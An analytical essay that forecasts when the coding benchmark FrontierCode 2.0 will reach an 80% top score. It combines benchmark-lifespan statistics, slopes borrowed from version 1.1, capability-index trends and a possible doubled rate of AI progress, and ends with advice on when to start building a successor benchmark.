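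In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss on code from OpenAI's own projects that had been kept out of training fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. METR puts the multiple between four and ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

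Coding scores won't necessarily rise seven times as fast, because the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that models learn to write code, among other things, during this stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that difference equals more than a year and a half of progress.

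OpenAI's loss had also barely changed before 2026, so even a sevenfold increase may be modest in absolute terms. Coding scores rose enormously in the almost three years between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the two models differed little in loss.

Data from open-weight models give a rough idea of how much progress the loss misses. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that the ECI still rises 52% as fast among reasoning models with the same loss as it does for the best open-weight models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). It is unclear whether this holds for the leading closed models.

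The break may be temporary too. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements all at once. According to Techkoll, METR sees a similar but less clear acceleration in Anthropic's loss, and no matching break in the ECI or in METR's own capability index. METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how well models use longer outputs, which can raise benchmark scores without changing the loss. The loss data therefore justify giving a faster scenario some weight, but they are a poor basis for choosing its speed.

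A doubled rate has better support, at least for one company. METR's 1.9-fold estimate, reported in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), comes from Anthropic's own capability index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's broader estimate as about twice the March 2024 to October 2025 rate, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

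METR thinks AI's help with research probably caused much of the acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests another explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed once, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so once, in late 2025, so Anthropic may have gained the benefits of the same training method later. If so, there is no reason to expect another doubling. But Anthropic's models hold many of the agentic coding records, so its pace could affect those benchmarks more than it affects a general index.

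### Mixing two rates

When it is unclear whether the rate has changed, a forecaster can make a forecast for each possibility. For example, suppose a hypothetical benchmark has a ceiling of 100% and a record of 50% on 1 January 2027. The record would reach 90% in 18 months at the old rate of 0.122 logits a month, or in nine months at twice that rate.

Each date is itself uncertain. Suppose the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both scenarios. If w is the probability of the faster scenario, the chance that the record has reached 90% by month t is

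P(t) = w × P_fast(t) + (1 − w) × P_old(t)

P_fast and P_old are the chances under each scenario. The forecaster can find the mixture's median, the month when P(t) reaches 50%, by trying different months in a spreadsheet.

| Forecast | Median date for 90% | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Old rate | July 2028 | January 2028 to March 2029 |
| Twice the old rate | October 2027 | July 2027 to February 2028 |
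| Mixture, 30% on the faster rate | Mid-April 2028 | August 2027 to January 2029 |
| Mixture, 50% on the faster rate | Late January 2028 | Late July 2027 to December 2028 |

Giving the faster rate a 30% weight moves the median only about two and a half months earlier than at the old rate, but it moves the start of the interval more than four months earlier. The start of the interval matters most to a team that needs a successor benchmark ready in time. Averaging the two rates before calculating the wait would give 13.8 months instead of 15.4, which is too early because doubling the rate only halves the wait.

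The 30% weight is a judgement. It seems reasonable as long as METR's evidence for a doubling comes from one company and the general index shows no break, but another forecaster could defend 15% or 50%. Publishing the weight along with the date lets readers substitute their own weight.

New scores should change the weight on the faster rate gradually, because switching to it entirely would again mean extrapolating from a short period of fast progress. After four months, the record would be 62% at the old rate and 73% at the faster one. Suppose the actual record is 70% and records vary around their trend with a standard deviation of about 0.3 logits. That result is 1.9 times as likely under the faster rate, so the probability of the faster rate rises from 30% to 44%.

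A third scenario can be a plateau, in which the record never reaches 90%. If this has a probability of 10%, the faster rate 30% and the old rate 60%, the median moves from mid-April to early May 2028. The 80% interval then has no upper end, because the 10% of outcomes above it are those in which the record never reaches 90%.

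## A complete forecast for a current benchmark

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October 2026 with a top score of 45.5%. This forecast is dated 5 December 2026, so it relies on little data, as real forecasts often do. It is an illustration of the method, because several inputs are judgements that another forecaster could reasonably replace.

### Tasks and grading

FrontierCode tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's work, not just whether the code runs correctly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for version 1.0 based on projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. The model gets a short request and the project's guidelines, and has to infer the rest from the code.

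Each task has a list of weighted requirements. Some are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before accepting the change. A solution that fails any blocker scores 0, and any other solution scores the weighted share of requirements it meets. Tests check most of the behaviour, and an AI model judges qualities such as readability. The grader also runs the tests written by the model being tested on the unrepaired code, where they should fail.

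One task requires a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that handles every warning in a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and sent the rest directly to the error output. The user would see the same text either way, but the solution fails a blocker and scores 0. Lu and colleagues object that the code would break if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text.

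Version 2.0 keeps this method and makes the tasks larger. Cognition reports that the reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and the tasks come from 55% more projects and have 43% more blockers. Many of the new requirements concern thoroughness. For example, if a request describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in related code, the model should fix both.

Cognition also sells the coding agent Devin and trains its own models, so it has an interest in the results. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio et al., 2026) describes using the same principles of good engineering in FrontierCode and in training. That could favour Cognition's models, but its latest, SWE-2, did badly on version 2.0. Cognition built SWE-2 by further training the open model Kimi K3, which SWE-2 beat by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 points on version 2.0. The gain from Cognition's training therefore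 carried over to the new tasks, which is evidence that SWE-2 had not merely been fitted to the old ones.

### Two versions in under five months

Version 1.0 came out on 8 June 2026 with 150 tasks. The headline score usually covers the 100 hardest, called Main. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on Main at launch. *AI Benchmark Update* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 came out a day later and scored 46.3%. Cognition's Scott Wu noted that the best score on the 50 hardest tasks rose from 13.4% to 29.3%.

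Cognition revised the benchmark within a month. Pan and colleagues give Opus 4.8 a score of 46.5% on version 1.1, so the revision raised the same model's score by 12.2 points, slightly more than the gain from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. A chart joining the two versions would show the record rising 20 points between June and October, but on version 1.1 alone, the gain from Opus 4.8 to the last record holder was 8.1 points.

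The top score on version 1.1 was near 53.5% in July. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reported 53.3% for GPT-6 Astra in September, and LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* lists 54.6% for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 5 October. Cognition replaced the benchmark three weeks later, 141 days after the launch of version 1.0.

This looks like stagnation. The fifth-best model was at most 6.6 points behind Opus 5.5, which is less than one standard error by the textbook formula for 100 tasks. That formula overstates the noise, partly because each score averages five runs, but the top scores were still close. Models were also still improving elsewhere. Between Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra, the ECI rose by about 8 points, or seven months of progress at the recent rate, while the FrontierCode score rose by less than 7 points.

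There are two reasons for doubt. The record was nearly flat for less than three months, and SWE-bench Verified stayed flat for longer than that before jumping 13 points. The ceiling is also unknown. If subjective requirements kept even excellent solutions from averaging more than about 60%, version 1.1 was close to saturated.

Cognition didn't have to settle this before replacing the benchmark, because it wanted larger and more varied tasks and a test that separated models more clearly. A maker can have good reasons like these at any score, so it can replace a benchmark long before saturation.

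### How far each model fell

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 | 1.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 | 2.5 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 | 2.8 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 | 3.3 |
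| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 | 3.7 |

SWE-2's score also fell steeply between versions of Terminal-Bench. The model scored 92.8% on version 2.1, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1's 91.4%, but only 27.3% on version 4.0, where Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Its drop on FrontierCode 2.0 is therefore probably not a quirk of that benchmark's grading.

Version 2.0 is much harder than version 1.1 for the weaker models but only slightly harder for the two that set the frontier score. Those two models' small losses matter most for a forecast. Version 2.0 scores also vary more with ability, so they should rise faster than version 1.1 scores as models improve.

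### The question and the ceiling

The end point is a frontier score of 80%, as in the earlier estimate from lifespans. It suits a team planning a successor benchmark, because the period of fast gains is mostly over by then. A company choosing between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra would need a different end point, because their scores are already only 2.7 points apart.

The forecast question is "When will Cognition release results showing a model with a score of at least 80.0% on FrontierCode 2.0, at its best reasoning effort and in any scaffold?" The question specifies the score because Cognition also publishes a pass rate, the share of solutions that clear every blocker. A passing solution can still lose marks, so the pass rate is never lower than the score. Each result is dated by the model's general release. If Cognition stops updating version 2.0 first, the question resolves as "replaced".

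No scores for newer models seem to have appeared since the benchmark's launch. The most obvious missing score is for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released 13 days later (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Nobody appears to have published an independent audit either, so we have to estimate the ceiling from what is known about the grading. Some evidence suggests it is high. Lu and colleagues had each author write a valid alternative solution to check that the requirements weren't too rigid, and the grader can adapt its tests to a different function name or error message. But a model can lose all credit for a task over a maintainer's preference, as in the `LOG_WARNING()` task, and version 2.0 has more blockers. In METR's study, maintainers approved only 68% of human patches that their own projects had accepted.

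A reasonable range for the ceiling is 75% to 97%, with 90% as the central value. This forecast gives a 15% chance that the ceiling is below 80%, in which case the record never reaches the end point.

### Three estimates

The eight coding benchmarks examined earlier had a median life of 15 months. FrontierCode 1.0 and 1.1 add a ninth case, replaced after about five months, but the median stays at 15. Giving recent benchmarks more weight cut the original median to 8 months. The geometric mean of the two medians, √(8 × 15) ≈ 11 months, puts the record score at 80% in late September 2027. The opening score of 45.5% is another reason to forecast less than 15 months, because Terminal-Bench 2.0, which started closest to that score, reached 80% in four months.

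Curve fitting is the method that lacks data, because version 2.0 has only one dated frontier score. The best substitute is to borrow a slope from version 1.1 and adjust it. With a ceiling of 90% on both versions, Opus 4.8's 46.5% has a logit of 0.067 and Opus 5.5's 54.6% has a logit of 0.433. Their releases were 3.84 months apart:

slope on version 1.1 = (0.433 − 0.067)/3.84 = 0.095 logits a month

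A line fitted to the eight models' logits on the two versions rises 2.8 logits on version 2.0 for each logit on version 1.1. The estimated slope on version 2.0 is therefore 0.095 × 2.8 = 0.27 a month. On that version, Opus 5.5's logit is 0.022 and the logit of 80% is 2.079, so

waiting time = (2.079 − 0.022)/0.27 = 7.7 months

This gives mid-May 2027, counting from Opus 5.5's release on 22 September 2026. The result hardly depends on the unknown ceiling of version 1.1. If that ceiling was only 60%, the slope on version 1.1 is about three times as steep, but the multiplier falls to about 1, and the slope on version 2.0 comes out at 0.29.

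The forecast depends heavily on two scores from one laboratory. If the true gain between them were 5 points instead of 8.1, the wait would be about a year.

The estimate from general ability also has to borrow from version 1.1, because only one model with a score on version 2.0, GPT-6 Astra, has an ECI value in the records used here. Four models have both an ECI value and a score on version 1.1:

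| Model | ECI | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 46.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 50.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 53.3% |

With a ceiling of 90%, their logits rise by 0.056 per ECI point. Multiplying by 2.8 gives 0.156 for version 2.0. GPT-6 Astra's 42.8% there has a logit of −0.098, so a model on the same line needs

(2.079 + 0.098)/0.156 = 14 more ECI points

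to score 80%. Epoch AI puts recent growth at 14 points a year, which means a wait of 12 months from mid-September 2026.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the index's growth rate nearly doubled in April 2024. It could do so again, so this forecast gives a doubled rate a 30% weight within the ability method, as in the earlier example of mixing two rates.

### Correcting for selection

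Cognition chose the hardest tasks for Main, probably judging difficulty by how models performed. Opus 4.8 had the highest score when version 1.0 came out. If its failures helped determine which tasks were chosen, Li's experiments suggest that this lowered its recorded score by around three points.

It is unclear whether Cognition selected tasks this way, so the forecast adds half of that penalty, 1.5 points, to Opus 4.8's score. This lowers the borrowed slope from 0.27 to 0.22 and moves the curve's date from mid-May to early July 2027. The ability estimate's date moves less, from mid-September to early October, because that estimate also uses three other models.

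The forecast needs no adjustment for other biases. Cognition reports each model at its best effort level, which slightly inflates scores, but the question resolves on scores chosen in the same way. Laboratories and trackers already follow FrontierCode, so a record of well-known benchmarks is a fair comparison. The result for Fable 5.2 is missing, so the frontier may already be well above 45.5%, but both slopes allow for progress since September.

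### One distribution

To combine the three methods into a single forecast, we model each waiting time as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The standard deviation is 0.7 for lifespans, because there are so few cases, and 0.5 for the others.

| Estimate | Median date for 80% | Months after release | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifespans | Late September 2027 | 11.0 | 40% |
| Borrowed curve | Early July 2027 | 8.3 | 20% |
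| General ability, current rate | Early October 2027 | 11.3 | 28% |
| General ability, doubled rate | Late March 2027 | 4.9 | 12% |

The curve gets the lowest weight of the three methods because it rests on so little. It also shares the assumed ceiling and the factor of 2.8 with the ability estimate, so giving both a high weight would count the same assumptions twice. The chance that the record has reached 80% by a given month, assuming the ceiling allows it, is

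P(t) = 0.40 × P_life(t) + 0.20 × P_curve(t) + 0.28 × P_ability(t) + 0.12 × P_fast(t)

At 9.5 months after release, the four chances are 42%, 61%, 36% and 91%:

0.40 × 0.42 + 0.20 × 0.61 + 0.28 × 0.36 + 0.12 × 0.91 = 0.50

The median is therefore mid-August 2027. Solving for 10% and 90% in the same way gives an 80% interval from early March 2027 to mid-August 2028. Including the 15% chance that a score of 80% is unreachable moves the median to late September 2027, and the interval then has no upper end.

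Those dates assume that Cognition keeps testing new models on version 2.0, which it may well stop doing. An estimate from the nine past cases, which treats replacement and saturation as competing outcomes, gives a 44% chance that replacement comes first. Cognition's own history suggests a higher figure, because it revised version 1.0 within a month and replaced version 1.1 about four months later. **This forecast gives a 60% chance that version 2.0 will be replaced before the record score reaches 80%**, so the date when it would have reached 80% will probably never be known.

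### What should change the forecast

A score for Fable 5.2 would be the most useful new information. The curve and ability estimates imply that a model released in early November should score about 52 or 53%. The table shows how far this and other observations should move the combined median. The amounts come from rerunning the estimates, except for the replacement chances, which are judgements.

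| Observation | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 scores 5 points above or below expectation | Median three weeks earlier or later |
| Fable 5.2 scores about 58% | Also raise the weight on the doubled rate from 30% to 40% |
| An audit puts the ceiling near 85% | Median six weeks later |
| An audit puts the ceiling near 100% | Median six weeks earlier; chance of never reaching 80% falls to almost zero |
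| An audit puts the ceiling below 80% | Drop the 80% end point and choose a lower one |
| Tasks or solutions leak | Chance of replacement first rises to 85%; stop treating new records as evidence of ability |
| Cognition announces version 3.0 | Chance of replacement first rises to 95% |

One high score is not a good reason to change the forecast's slope. If Fable 5.2 scored 65%, a line through that score and Opus 5.5's would reach 80% before the end of January 2027, but two scores seven weeks apart are not enough evidence for that date.

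Lu and colleagues keep the tasks private, but the projects and their later fixes are public, so a leak could be hard to spot. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* describes removing 63 solutions from another coding test because the model had recalled the original fix. Memory should help less on FrontierCode 2.0, where Cognition's reference solution differs from the project's own in 80% of tasks, though it could still help a model find the right files. If a rerun without suspect tasks lowers the record score by 5 points, the forecaster should use the lower score to estimate ability and the published one to predict how the question resolves.

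A version 2.1 would need a new forecast even if most of the tasks stayed the same, because changed tasks start a new series, as with Terminal-Bench. Running Opus 5.5 on both versions would show how far to move the dates. If the revision raised scores as much as the one from 1.0 to 1.1 did, the curve would reach 80% about two and a half months earlier.

### When to start on a successor

Building a benchmark of 150 tasks at 40 hours each takes 6,000 hours of expert work, or 300 hours for each of 20 maintainers. Maintainers of large projects might spare ten hours a week, so the work would take 30 weeks, or about seven months. Cognition went from version 1.0 to 2.0 in less than five months, but it already had the maintainers, the grading tools and perhaps some of the tasks.

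If a successor takes seven months to build, a team aiming to finish by the median date of mid-August 2027 would start in mid-January. That is too late for a cautious team, because there is an even chance that the record will pass 80% before the successor is ready. A team willing to accept only a one-in-four chance, after allowing for a ceiling below 80%, would need to finish by mid-May. It would have had to start in mid-October 2026, a week before version 2.0 came out.

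The forecast supports starting now. A team that begins in early December 2026 would finish in early July 2027, with about a 35% chance that the record has already passed 80%. Each month of delay adds about six percentage points to that risk. The team could reduce the risk by releasing 50 finished tasks early, but small differences between models would be harder to detect with so few tasks.

The successor's tasks also have to be hard enough for the models of July 2027. If the best model then scores 80% on FrontierCode 2.0, its odds of solving a task are 4 to 1. For that model to start at 25% on the successor, or odds of 1 to 3, the new tasks must reduce its odds by a factor of 12. The move from version 1.1 to 2.0 reduced the leader's odds by a factor of only 1.4. Even a factor of 4, similar to the move from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro, would give the successor an opening score of 50%,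 which is higher than version 2.0's opening score.
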